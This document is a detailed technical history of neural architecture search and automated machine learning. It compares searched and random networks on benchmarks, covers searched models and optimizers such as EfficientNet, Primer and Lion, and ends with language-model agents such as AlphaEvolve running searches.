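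They then gave ENAS and NAO the true accuracies from Google's table instead of the scores from shared weights. The average accuracy of the networks that ENAS found rose from 91.83% to 93.54%, and its chance of beating ten random draws rose from 7% to 90%. For NAO the chance rose from 62% to 92%. The controller could learn well when the scores were accurate. But the true accuracies were available only because Google had already trained every network in the space, and weight sharing was meant to avoid that training.

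This finding does not cover every form of weight sharing. DARTS never ranks separate architectures during its search, so Yu and colleagues could not apply the test to it. They also noted that a Google team had earlier reported a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 with a different procedure, which randomly drops paths while training the shared weights. That team estimated the correlation from a small sample of architectures.

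### Eight methods on five datasets

Comparing two search methods by their published accuracy is misleading if they use different search spaces and train their final networks differently. Researchers at Huawei wanted a measure that would cancel out both. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, took the code for eight methods and ran each method eight times. They also drew eight random architectures from that method's own search space and trained them with that method's own code. The relative improvement is

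$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

where $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched networks and $Acc_r$ is that of the random ones. If the random networks average 97.0% and the searched ones 97.3%, the relative improvement is 0.31%. The random networks are again a baseline without any selection.

They used five image datasets. Two were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes. The other three contain images of sports events, indoor scenes and flowers. The table shows six of the eight methods. PDARTS, StacNAS and CNAS are variants of DARTS.

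| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sports | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDARTS | 0.52% | 1.20% | 0.51% | 1.19% | 0.20% |
| DARTS | 0.32% | 0.23% | −0.13% | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| StacNAS | 0.43% | 2.87% | 0.38% | 0.05% | −0.16% |
| ENAS | 0.01% | −3.44% | 0.67% | 0.13% | 0.47% |
| NAO | 0.44% | −0.01% | −2.05% | −1.53% | −0.13% |
| CNAS | 0.74% | −0.89% | −1.06% | −0.66% | −2.48% |

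In 13 of the 40 results for all eight methods, the searched networks were worse on average than random ones. PDARTS was the only method to improve on the random average on every dataset. CNAS had the largest gain on CIFAR-10 but did worse than random on the other four datasets. Yang and colleagues suspected that developers had tuned their methods' hyperparameters on CIFAR-10 and that the settings did not carry over to the other datasets. None of the papers had reported how long that tuning took.

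The measure makes gains on CIFAR-10 look small, even though going from 97.0% to 97.3% removes a tenth of the remaining errors. But better training produced much larger gains. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space in ten different ways, from a plain procedure to one that included cutout, other techniques to reduce memorising, more filters and 1,500 epochs instead of 600. Accuracy differed by more than three percentage points between these two procedures, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the best training, one of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the record at the time.

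### What eight random draws are worth

To see why searching gained so little, Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space. The architectures averaged 97.03% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, a spread less than half as large as the difference made by the training method.

These figures make it possible to estimate how well a small random search would do. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of eight draws lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean:

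$$97.03 + 1.42 \times 0.23 \approx 97.36$$

Some of that lead is luck. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 architectures with a different seed, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, and tau between the two rankings was only 0.48. Differences of that size imply that about a quarter of the variance among the 214 networks is training noise. If retrained, the winner would therefore lose about a quarter of its lead and score about 97.3%.

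In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, DARTS was about 0.3 points above the random average, so one DARTS search roughly matched the best of eight random draws. The gain was modest, but it saved compute, since training eight networks in full takes about 12 GPU-days, compared with about 2.5 for one DARTS search and the training of its result. Random search needs early stopping or weight sharing to compete on compute.

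Other estimates of the DARTS advantage are lower. Yu and colleagues measured an advantage of 0.18 points, too little to rule out chance. The four cells from Li and Talwalkar's rerun had errors of 2.92%, 2.77%, 3.00% and 3.05%, an average of 2.94%. That is almost the same as the 2.97% for the 214 random networks, though the two teams used different code. The best of four random draws should have an error of about 2.73%, so keeping the best of four cells could account for most of what the rerun achieved.

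### Matching random search and matching the average

Li and Talwalkar's random search scored thousands of candidates and kept the best. Its success suggests that choosing among random candidates achieves most of what DARTS and ENAS do, and that the controller or the gradients add little. The other two teams, Yu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, did not choose among their random candidates. A method that only equals their baseline has therefore gained nothing from searching, either because it scores candidates badly or because the candidates are nearly all alike.

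The average accuracy of a search space and the result of a random search can be far apart. In Google's table of 423,624 networks, the average accuracy is 90.93%, with a standard deviation of 5.84 points because some of the networks barely work. A random search that trains 2,000 of them and keeps the best gets 93.66%. Matching that result would be respectable for a search method in this space, but matching only the average would be a failure. In the DARTS space, the average and the best of eight differ by only a third of a point.

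The average is so high in the DARTS space probably because people had built much of their knowledge into it before any search began. To test how much the choice of operations mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced the efficient convolutions with a deliberately inefficient set, including filters 11 pixels wide. The average accuracy of 56 random networks fell by only 0.18 points. The number of cells in the stack, which people choose, had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues concluded that most of the accuracy came from the hand-designed arrangement around the searched operations.

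By 2018, researchers had built a search space in which the average random network had a lower error than the best network from the first large search. Random networks from this space, DARTS, had an average error of 2.97%, compared with 3.65% for the network that Zoph and Le had found after training 12,800 candidates, and they had about a tenth as many weights. Newer training techniques such as cutout account for part of the difference in error.

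A narrow search space leaves little room for new designs, so Yang and colleagues wanted wider spaces that included bad networks and perhaps some original ones.

### Guided search in wider spaces

Guided search does beat random search when candidates differ more. Yu and colleagues used a table from *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019). Ying's team listed every cell with up to seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation, and removed duplicates. They trained each of the remaining roughly 423,000 networks three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs. The five million training runs took more than 100 TPU-years. Anyone could then look up a network's accuracy in milliseconds instead of training it.

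The precomputed results in NAS-Bench-101 let Ying and colleagues run each search method 500 times, which would otherwise have taken over 900 TPU-years. Regularized evolution (the method behind AmoebaNet) and two forms of Bayesian optimization began to outperform random search after about 25 networks. They reached random search's final accuracy about five times faster and then kept improving. Reinforcement learning also beat random search but improved more slowly, and a third Bayesian method did no better than random. Evolution works here because cells within about six small changes of each other have similar accuracies, and over a third of the space lies within six changes of one of the very best cells. A random draw has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of picking one of those cells.

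Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, measured how much a search method could improve on random search. They looked up as many as 2,000 trained networks per search and averaged the results over 600 searches.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random search, 2,000 networks | 93.66% |
| Regularized evolution, 2,000 networks | 93.97% |
| Choosing by the validation score of every network | 94.18% |
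| Best network in the table | 94.32% |

Nobody can expect a search to find the last of these, because validation scores are noisy and even someone who knew every score would usually pick a different network. The realistic target is 94.18%. Random search fell 0.52 points short of it, and evolution closed about 60% of that gap. Wen and colleagues nearly closed the rest with a simple method. They trained 172 random networks, fitted a model that predicts accuracy from the architecture, and then trained only the networks with the best predictions. This method came close to the target after about 1,000 networks. Wen and colleagues called a half-point gap large. The biggest gain on CIFAR-10 in the study by Yang and colleagues was slightly larger, but it had seemed small next to the effect of training.

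A stronger reply came from tests on ImageNet. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* that most of the negative results came from small datasets and restricted search spaces. Hanxiao Liu, the lead developer of DARTS, worked on both replies, so they came partly from people whose methods had been criticized. Bender and colleagues searched for networks that classify an image within a fixed time on a phone. Like ENAS, their method, TuNAS, uses shared weights and a controller trained with REINFORCE. The table gives validation accuracy in three search spaces.

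| Search space | Size | Average random network | Best of 50 | Best of 250 | TuNAS | Best known design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | $10^{21}$ | 74.1% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | $10^{28}$ | 72.1% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Like MobileNetV3 | $10^{43}$ | 71.7% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

Training 50 random networks took two to three times as much computation as a TuNAS search, but random search still scored about one point lower in the smallest space and two points lower in the others. Bender and colleagues repeated the whole search five times in each space, so a lucky run cannot explain the result.

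In the original ProxylessNAS space, designers had fixed the number of filters in each layer, copying values found by an earlier search that used more compute. When Bender and colleagues enlarged the space by letting the number of filters vary, the average random network became two points worse. TuNAS did no worse, because it could find good values. Guided search is therefore most useful for decisions that people have not already made well.

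The random search trained every candidate for 90 epochs, without the early stopping or weight sharing that Li and Talwalkar had used, so some of TuNAS's lead may come from using less compute to score each candidate rather than from its controller. TuNAS only slightly outperformed the best known designs in each space.

Bender and colleagues also confirmed that earlier papers had credited architectures with gains that came from training. MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network, had a published test accuracy of 72.0%, and ProxylessNAS, one found by search, had 74.6%. With the same up-to-date training, the two networks reached 73.3% and 74.9%. This reduced ProxylessNAS's lead from 2.6 points to 1.6, and ProxylessNAS was slightly slower to run.

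### Benchmarks, checklists and later comparisons

The criticism changed how researchers tested their methods. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) added a second public table, with only 15,625 cells but results on several datasets. Unlike the first table, it also suited methods that share weights, and the paper used it to compare ten search algorithms. Such tables let researchers run a method with many seeds using little compute. They also put every method in the same search space with the same training, so a method can no longer appear to search better just because its networks were trained better. But the networks in the tables are small. Ying and colleagues acknowledged that those in the first table fell short of the best accuracies on CIFAR-10, partly because they had left out larger cells and newer training techniques.

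Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, urged researchers to publish their code with every paper, because important settings are hidden in both the search method and the final training. Their checklist covers whether a paper compares methods on the same data, search space and training code, includes random search, and reports several runs with their seeds. Researchers adopted the checklist in later papers. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (2021) includes point-by-point answers to it and reports 100 runs of each experiment. *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) still includes the checklist, with a "yes" beside the question about random search.

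Other problems proved harder to fix. Search methods have hyperparameters of their own, and White and colleagues recommended tuning a method on one dataset and then keeping its settings fixed, since settings often fail to transfer. Published code also stops working. *Long-term Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2022) pointed out that the checklists cover the release of code at publication but not its upkeep when the software it depends on changes or disappears. The survey *Spiking Neural Network Architecture Search* (2025) cites an estimate that about 75% of published NAS methods do not run without repairs.

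Recent studies have made new comparisons with random search instead of repeating those of 2019, and the results still depend on the search space. In tests on images of diseased tissue in *One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025), random search was a strong baseline, but an evolutionary search with a carefully varied starting population consistently beat it. Shukla and colleagues wrote in 2026 that random search often matches or surpasses structured methods on a fixed budget, but their reason, that only a few settings matter, is the old argument against grid search.

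Some recent work reports its results much more carefully than the papers of 2018 did. *LESS* (2026), which tests an evolutionary method on the second public table, counts each independently seeded search as one observation. Its main comparison used 16 seeds, and a planned replication then used eight new ones.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) contains the closest recent parallel to the 2019 tests, using a search space written by a language model. Random search, using Li and Talwalkar's procedure, won on three of six tasks, and regularized evolution won on the other three. The researchers attributed this to the high density of strong candidates in the space.

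## What automated search contributed and where progress came from, 2019 to 2024

Between 2019 and 2023, Google researchers used automated search to produce two families of image networks, two variants of the Transformer, and an optimizer. Others used some of these for years. In nearly every case, the search started from a good human design, and people finished the result by hand. Search contributed much less to the language models that changed the field after 2020.

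### MobileNetV3: searching for speed

A network that runs on a phone has to be fast as well as accurate, and people find it hard to guess which layers will be slow on a particular chip. Software can simply measure the time. In the search described in *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), each candidate $m$ received the score

$$ACC(m) \times \left[\frac{LAT(m)}{TAR}\right]^{w}$$

where $ACC$ is accuracy, $LAT$ is the time the phone takes to classify one picture, and $TAR$ is the target time. The exponent $w$ is negative, so slow networks lose points. With $w = -0.07$, a network that takes twice as long needs about 5% more accuracy to tie, for example 78.7% instead of 75%. The time limit is therefore a soft one, and people decide how soft. For the smaller of their two networks, the Google team found that accuracy changed more steeply with speed, so they reset $w$ to −0.15 and searched again.

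For the larger network, the search led to much the same design as an earlier Google project, so the team reused that project's network, MnasNet-A1. A second program, NetAdapt, then trimmed its layers one step at a time, choosing cuts that saved the most time for the least loss of accuracy. The team then made two changes by hand that were outside the search space. They moved a slow layer near the end of the network to a point where it processed one position instead of 49, which saved 7 milliseconds, and they halved the number of filters in the first layer, which saved another 2.

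MobileNetV3-Large reached 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet and took 51 milliseconds per image on Google's first Pixel phone. MnasNet-A1 was just as accurate but took 71 milliseconds, so the two manual changes account for nearly half of the 20-millisecond difference. The hand-designed MobileNetV2 scored 72.0% and took 64 milliseconds. MobileNetV3 is still in use. *Hybrid Deep Learning for Traceability and Classification of Industrial Slate Tiles* (2026), for example, describes a system built partly on MobileNetV3-Small.

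### EfficientNet: a searched network and a scaling rule

*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) used the same search space as MnasNet and nearly the same search score. It replaced measured time with the number of operations per image, because Tan and Le had no particular device in mind, and set a target of 400 million. The search produced EfficientNet-B0, which resembles MnasNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 77.1%, compared with 76.0% for the hand-designed ResNet-50, which needs about ten times as many operations.

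Tan and Le then enlarged B0 by a rule of their own. Designers usually made a network deeper, made it wider, or fed it larger pictures. Tan and Le did all three together:

$$\text{depth} = \alpha^{\phi}, \quad \text{width} = \beta^{\phi}, \quad \text{resolution} = \gamma^{\phi}, \qquad \alpha\,\beta^2\gamma^2 \approx 2$$

Doubling the depth doubles the computation, while doubling the width or the resolution quadruples it, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are squared. Each increase of one in $\phi$ therefore roughly doubles the computation. A small grid search on B0 gave $\alpha = 1.2$, $\beta = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 1.15$, and Tan and Le kept these values for all the larger versions. They thought that searching on a large network would have given better results but required a prohibitive amount of computation.

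The largest version, B7, reached 84.3%, matching the best published network, an enlarged relative of AmoebaNet with 557 million weights. B7 had 66 million weights and ran about six times as fast on an ordinary processor.

Tan and Le's results partly show how much of this came from the search, because they also applied their scaling rule to hand-designed networks.

| Network | Starting design | Operations (billions) | ImageNet accuracy |
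|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, scaled by the rule | People | 1.3 | 77.4% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Search | 1.0 | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50, scaled by the rule | People | 16.7 | 78.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Search | 4.2 | 82.9% |

The searched starting point looks clearly better, but the table cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training settings customised for EfficientNet, which Tan and Le also credited. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Irwan Bello and colleagues found that with modern training and a different scaling rule, ResNets matched the accuracy of EfficientNets and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips. The number of operations was a poor guide to speed on that hardware. EfficientNet was still a success and became a common default for image tasks.

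### The Evolved Transformer

A team at Google designed the Transformer by hand in 2017. It reads all the words of a text in parallel instead of one after another, and its main operation, attention, lets the representation of each word draw on those of the others. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolution to search for a better version in a space of about $7 \times 10^{115}$ designs. The researchers deliberately tuned this space less than earlier teams had, but made sure it contained the Transformer and filled the starting population with copies of it.

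In small test searches, evolution improved on the Transformer only when the search started with copies of it. Across three searches for each setup, the best networks had an average validation perplexity (lower is better) of 4.50 when the search started with the Transformer and 5.23 when it started with random designs. The plain Transformer scored 4.75.

So and colleagues also failed to find an adequate proxy task that took less compute. They tried using part of the data and stopping early, but neither predicted well enough how a candidate would do on the full translation task. Instead, they trained every candidate briefly and continued only with those that beat the population's average. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates in the main search were dropped after this short first run.

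The winning network has wide convolutions and branches in the lower part of each block, while the upper part is almost identical to the Transformer's. Its lead over the Transformer on English–German translation shrank from 0.7 BLEU points at 7 million weights to 0.2 at about 220 million. Adjusting the depth as well brought a record score of 29.8. Two years later, *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reported 29.7 for a network chosen by random search among the parts of one large Transformer.

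Patterson and colleagues estimated that the Evolved Transformer matched the original Transformer's quality about 1.3 times faster overall. Google used the Evolved Transformer in its Meena chatbot, but GPT-3 and most later language models stayed close to the original design.

Search did better when it targeted a particular device. *HAT* (2020) measured the running time of 2,000 small Transformer variants on each device, trained a model to predict the running time of others, and used that model in an evolutionary search. The resulting networks were up to 3 times faster and 3.7 times smaller than the large Transformer.

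### Primer: two small changes to the Transformer

In a second attempt, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched over programs made of much smaller pieces, basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, although a program could build it from them. Because 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer's broke down numerically within five minutes of training, the team again started with copies of the Transformer. They evolved about 25,000 programs, looking for the lowest perplexity after a fixed amount of training.

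Two changes account for most of the improvement. The first squares the output of the ReLU function, so an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −2 still gives 0. The second adds a small convolution to attention, which computes three vectors for each word, called the query, key and value. The convolution mixes each of these with the corresponding vectors of the two previous words. The winning program also contained useless steps, such as multiplying some values by −1.12. The researchers tested the changes one at a time and recommended a simple version, Primer-EZ, that keeps only the squaring and the convolution.

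In the headline result, Primer reached the quality of T5, a Google language model, with 4.2 times less computation. The table shows how many TPU-hours three networks, each with about 537 million weights, needed to reach different levels of perplexity.

| Perplexity | Original T5 | Strengthened T5 | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | – | 16,500 | 8,300 |
| 12.35 | – | – | 17,300 |

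The strengthened T5 included some already known improvements, which alone cut the computation needed to reach the first target by a factor of 3.4. Primer cut it by only a further factor of 1.2. At the second target, Primer's advantage over the strengthened T5 was a factor of two, which is a fairer measure of what the search added. As So and colleagues pointed out, such ratios grow the longer a model of fixed size is trained, because the weaker model's progress flattens out first. Training the baseline for too long would inflate them, so the team copied T5's published setup exactly. When the models were trained to fill in gaps in a text instead, Primer did only as well as the strengthened Transformer.

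One improvement in the strengthened T5 uses the function $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Google researchers found this function by automated search in 2017 and named it Swish. It is part of SwiGLU, a gated layer that Noam Shazeer designed by hand in 2020 and that the Llama and Qwen families of language models use. Swish may be the most widespread result of automated search in today's models, though others had already proposed the same function without a search, under the name SiLU.

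Nvidia used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-H models and Microsoft used it in BitNet b1.58 2B4T, both released in 2025, but SwiGLU remained more common. Short convolutions on queries, keys and values also reappeared in 2025, for example in some layers of Qwen3-Next, though Primer was not their only source.

So and colleagues had good reason to test Primer in three separate codebases without retuning it. Earlier in 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google had published *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, in which they rebuilt dozens of proposed changes in one codebase and trained them under the same conditions. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that did were mostly minor changes or had originally been developed in the same codebase. People had designed nearly all of these modifications, so human research also has the problem of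 small gains that disappear in other people's code. Narang and colleagues also tested the Evolved Transformer but did not single it out as an improvement.

### Lion: an optimizer simplified by hand

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. Dean described a search for such rules in 2017, but most researchers kept using Adam and its variant AdamW, both designed by people. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) attributed this to the narrow search spaces of earlier attempts, which did not allow changes to how an optimizer keeps its running average of past gradients. Their own search space consisted of programs of any length, built from 45 mathematical functions.

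Good optimizers are very rare in this space of programs. The best of two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW. Regularized evolution that started from AdamW clearly beat both random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, although each of those used four times as much computation. In the DARTS space, by contrast, an average random network was nearly as good as one found by search.

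The search took about 3,000 TPU-days. Each candidate program was tested on a task that one chip could finish in 20 minutes, while the training runs it was meant for could be more than 10,000 times larger. Many programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on a larger one. This began early in half of 50 searches. The team therefore tested the most promising programs on tasks ten times larger, then the survivors on tasks a hundred times larger.

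The program that won still contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and other steps that made no difference. Chen and colleagues removed them and merged two averaging steps into one. What remained was Lion:

$$u = \mathrm{sign}\big(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g\big), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\,g$$

Here $g$ is the current gradient, $m$ is the running average of past gradients, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small. By default $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.99. Because $u$ keeps only the sign, every weight moves by the same amount apart from weight decay, whatever the size of its gradient. Lion stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two. One image model that needed 16 chips with AdamW fit on 8 with Lion.

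Lion's results depended on the kind of model. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of a mid-sized vision Transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%, but the gain fell to 0.7 points with stronger data augmentation. On ResNet-50, the gain was 0.1 points. In one experiment with image generators, Lion reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. On language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, Chen and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, which, like AdamW, was designed by hand, though the models trained with Lion did slightly better on a set of test tasks.

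Google put Lion into the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements, and MosaicML used it in 2023 to train MPT-7B, an open language model. But Lion did not displace AdamW, and when developers of large language models began to switch from AdamW in 2025, as with Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, they chose Muon, which people had designed. Lion's idea of basing updates on signs, which human designers had used since 1993, has held up better. The evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also arrived at updates based on signs, combined with parts of Adam.

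Searching directly over programs still takes a lot of computation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) leaves this method out of its experiments partly because the search that found Lion took 30,000 evaluations per run, even with a warm start, and each evaluation in reinforcement learning usually requires a compute-intensive simulation.

### AutoAugment and the two numbers that replaced it

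Data augmentation alters training pictures, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours, to give a network more varied examples. In 2018 Ekin Cubuk and colleagues at Google used a reinforcement learning controller to choose the alterations. Their system, AutoAugment, searched among about $10^{32}$ possible policies, each specifying which alterations to apply, with what probability and how strongly. Finding a policy for ImageNet took 15,000 GPU-hours, even though the search relied on two shortcuts, a smaller model and a reduced dataset, which are listed in Dong, Kedziora and colleagues' survey *Automated Deep Learning* (2021).

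AutoAugment helped an AmoebaNet reach 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and Tan and Le used it to train EfficientNet. But in 2019 Cubuk, Zoph and others showed with RandAugment that most of the search was unnecessary. RandAugment picks operations at random, and the user sets only how many to apply to each image and how strongly. A small grid search is enough to choose these two numbers. RandAugment did as well as AutoAugment on ResNet-50, and on EfficientNet-B7 it reached 85.0%, 0.6 points more than with AutoAugment.

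The simpler method could do better because it avoided the shortcuts. Larger networks and larger datasets turned out to need stronger augmentation, so a policy found with a small model and little data was too weak for the real task. The simpler method had only two numbers to choose, so the team could tune them directly on the real task.

RandAugment weakened the case for AutoAugment's search but did not undermine its main discovery, which was how much models could gain from better data augmentation. RandAugment also drew on nearly the same list of operations.

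### AutoML-Zero: learning algorithms from basic operations

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang, So and Le, 2020) went furthest in removing human knowledge from the search. It tested whether evolution could invent machine learning algorithms, starting with empty programs. Each candidate had three short functions: one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction, and one to learn from an example. Evolution filled these functions with basic operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, none of which referred to neural networks or gradients.

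On simple artificial tasks, the search rediscovered linear regression and then a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients. Programs evolved on real images acquired other well-known techniques, such as rescaling the gradient to a fixed size and averaging the weights over time. When training examples were few, evolution added noise that resembled dropout, a common protection against memorising the examples, and when training had to be short, it found a learning rate that decreased over time.

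These results are remarkable for a search that started from nothing, but the tasks were tiny. The programs only had to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures, such as birds and trucks, with each picture reduced to at most 256 numbers. The best program beat a simple hand-designed two-layer network by about two percentage points. Even for easy tasks, an acceptable program could be as rare as one in $10^{12}$, so the method needed candidates that were very quick to test. Everything it rediscovered was decades old or already common. AutoML-Zero inspired Chen and colleagues, including Real, in their work on Lion, but they searched only for an optimizer and started from AdamW.

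### Tables and routine tuning

Hyperparameter tuning, the least publicised part of AutoML, became the most routine. Google engineers have tuned systems with an internal service called Vizier since before 2017, and free tools such as Optuna, released in 2019, offer Bayesian optimization and early stopping in a few lines of code. The user still decides which hyperparameters to vary, over what ranges, and what to measure.

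AutoML also worked well on tabular data, such as customer records or sensor readings, where training a model can take seconds. In 2020 Nick Erickson and colleagues at Amazon released AutoGluon, which needs only a table and the name of the column to predict. In two popular Kaggle competitions, it beat 99% of the participating data scientists after four hours of training on the raw data. This comes closer than anything else in the field to the 2017 hope that software could stand in for an expert. But AutoGluon did little searching. It trained a fixed selection of standard models, mostly with hyperparameters its developers had preset using their own expertise, and combined the models' predictions in layers.

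### Where the large gains came from

The biggest advances of these years came from the Transformer, pretraining and scale rather than from automated search. In pretraining, a model learns to predict words in a huge collection of text before anyone adapts it to a task. Models also grew, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights in 2019 to GPT-3's 175 billion a year later. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with more than 10,000 times the computation that Google had used for the larger of the original Transformers.

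Data and human feedback mattered just as much. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on about four times as much text as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. The two took about the same amount of computation to train, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. In the same year, OpenAI used human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions. It had people rank the model's answers, trained a second model to predict their rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model predicted would rank highly. Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

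Patterson and colleagues compared training a Transformer on a 2017 graphics processor with training a model of equal quality at Google in 2021, and found that the energy used had fallen by a factor of 83. This was the product of three factors: 13.7 from better chips, 4.2 from Primer, which was found by architecture search, and 1.4 from an efficient data centre. A fourfold saving is valuable to anyone who trains large models, and the search used only 6.2 megawatt-hours, but better hardware saved more. Human designers were also finding savings. GLaM, a Google model from 2021, had seven times as many weights as GPT-3 but used only 8% of them for any one word. It performed better than GPT-3 and took 2.8 times less energy to train.

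### Why large language models were hard to search

Nobody could train thousands of candidates the size of a large language model, so a search had to use smaller tasks as substitutes. But So and colleagues had already failed to find a substitute that worked for translation, and in the search that produced Lion, candidates easily overfit to the substitute tasks.

Transformers also left less for architecture search to find. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a Transformer's performance depends strongly on its size, data and computation, and only weakly on its shape. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. *Rethink the Future of AutoML*, an undated essay on a personal website, adds that Transformers had made network design more uniform. A mature Transformer has a fixed pattern of connections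 and a few numbers to set, such as its depth and width. White and colleagues observe that searching over such settings, with the connections and operations fixed, is strictly speaking hyperparameter tuning. The essay concludes that language models may reduce architecture search to niche uses, such as fitting networks to unusual devices.

Small differences in loss are not worthless, however. So and colleagues confirmed that if each model has the best size for its budget, its loss falls roughly as

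$$L = a\,C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is the training computation and $a$ and $k$ are constants. Better architectures had a lower $a$ but about the same $k$. If two architectures have constants $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first needs $(a_1/a_2)^{1/k}$ times as much computation to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues estimated $k$ at about 0.05, which makes the exponent 20. An architecture whose loss is 1% lower therefore saves about 18% of the computation, and one whose loss is 3% lower saves nearly half. On a training run that costs many millions of dollars, that is a great deal of money. The trouble for a search is that it has to detect a difference of 1% with short, noisy trials on small models, and then hope that it persists at a thousand times the size.

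### Scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer

Researchers dealt with this by running fewer trials and relying more on theory. To plan a large model, they train a series of small ones with different amounts of computation, fit a curve such as the one above, and extend it to the amount available for the large model. Before training Chinchilla, DeepMind's team trained more than 400 smaller models this way, the largest with about 16 billion weights. They concluded that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion as computation increases. An architecture search would have treated model size as one more choice to test at full scale. Researchers can also use these curves to compare two architectures. If one architecture's curve stays below the other's and parallel to it over a wide range of computation, its advantage will probably last.

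Training settings posed a similar problem, because the best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft and OpenAI, addressed this in *Tensor Programs V* in 2022. The paper showed how to adjust the initial weights and each layer's learning rate to a network's width so that each training step has a similar effect at any width. With the Adam optimizer, for instance, the learning rate of the inner layers must be inversely proportional to the width, so if 0.016 works best at a width of 256 units, the rate at 4,096 units should be 0.001. A researcher can then tune the small model thoroughly and convert its settings for the large one without tuning the large one.

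They tested this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. They tuned a model of 40 million weights by random search, transferred the settings to the larger model, and got better results than OpenAI had published for that size. The tuning took 7% as much computation as the single large training run. The method does not reliably transfer settings that prevent memorising, such as dropout, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the width of the network.

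Like the early architecture searches, this procedure scores candidates that need little compute in place of those that need a lot. Here, though, mathematical analysis gives a reason to expect the settings that work best in small models to also work best at full size. The procedure picks those settings by random search, which Bergstra and Bengio had recommended ten years earlier.

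## Language-model agents take up the search, 2025 to 2026

Zoph and Le had to widen their best network by hand, because the extra filters were outside the controller's search space. A language model that writes code can make such a change by editing a line. It can also swap the optimizer or add a kind of layer that was not in a predefined search space. Its training text included much of the machine learning literature, so it starts with some information about which changes tend to work.

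From 2025, researchers increasingly used language models as research agents, which propose an experiment, write the code, run it, interpret the result and repeat. In some studies, the language model only replaces the search strategy and proposes candidates. In others, it also writes the search space, picks the research question or drafts the paper. Performance estimation has changed least, because in most of these studies the software still trains a network, usually a small one for a short time, and scores it.

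### Evolution with a language model

One early approach kept the evolutionary search but had a language model write the altered networks, whereas AmoebaNet's algorithm had altered parent networks at random. David So, who had led the searches behind the Evolved Transformer and Primer, developed this approach with two colleagues in 2023.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which applies this method to many kinds of program. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write a test that scores any version automatically. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the software runs and scores each edited program, and the better ones go into later prompts as examples. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Only Google could measure those gains, but outsiders can check the mathematical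 results more easily. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. About a month later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues published a version that works without complex numbers.

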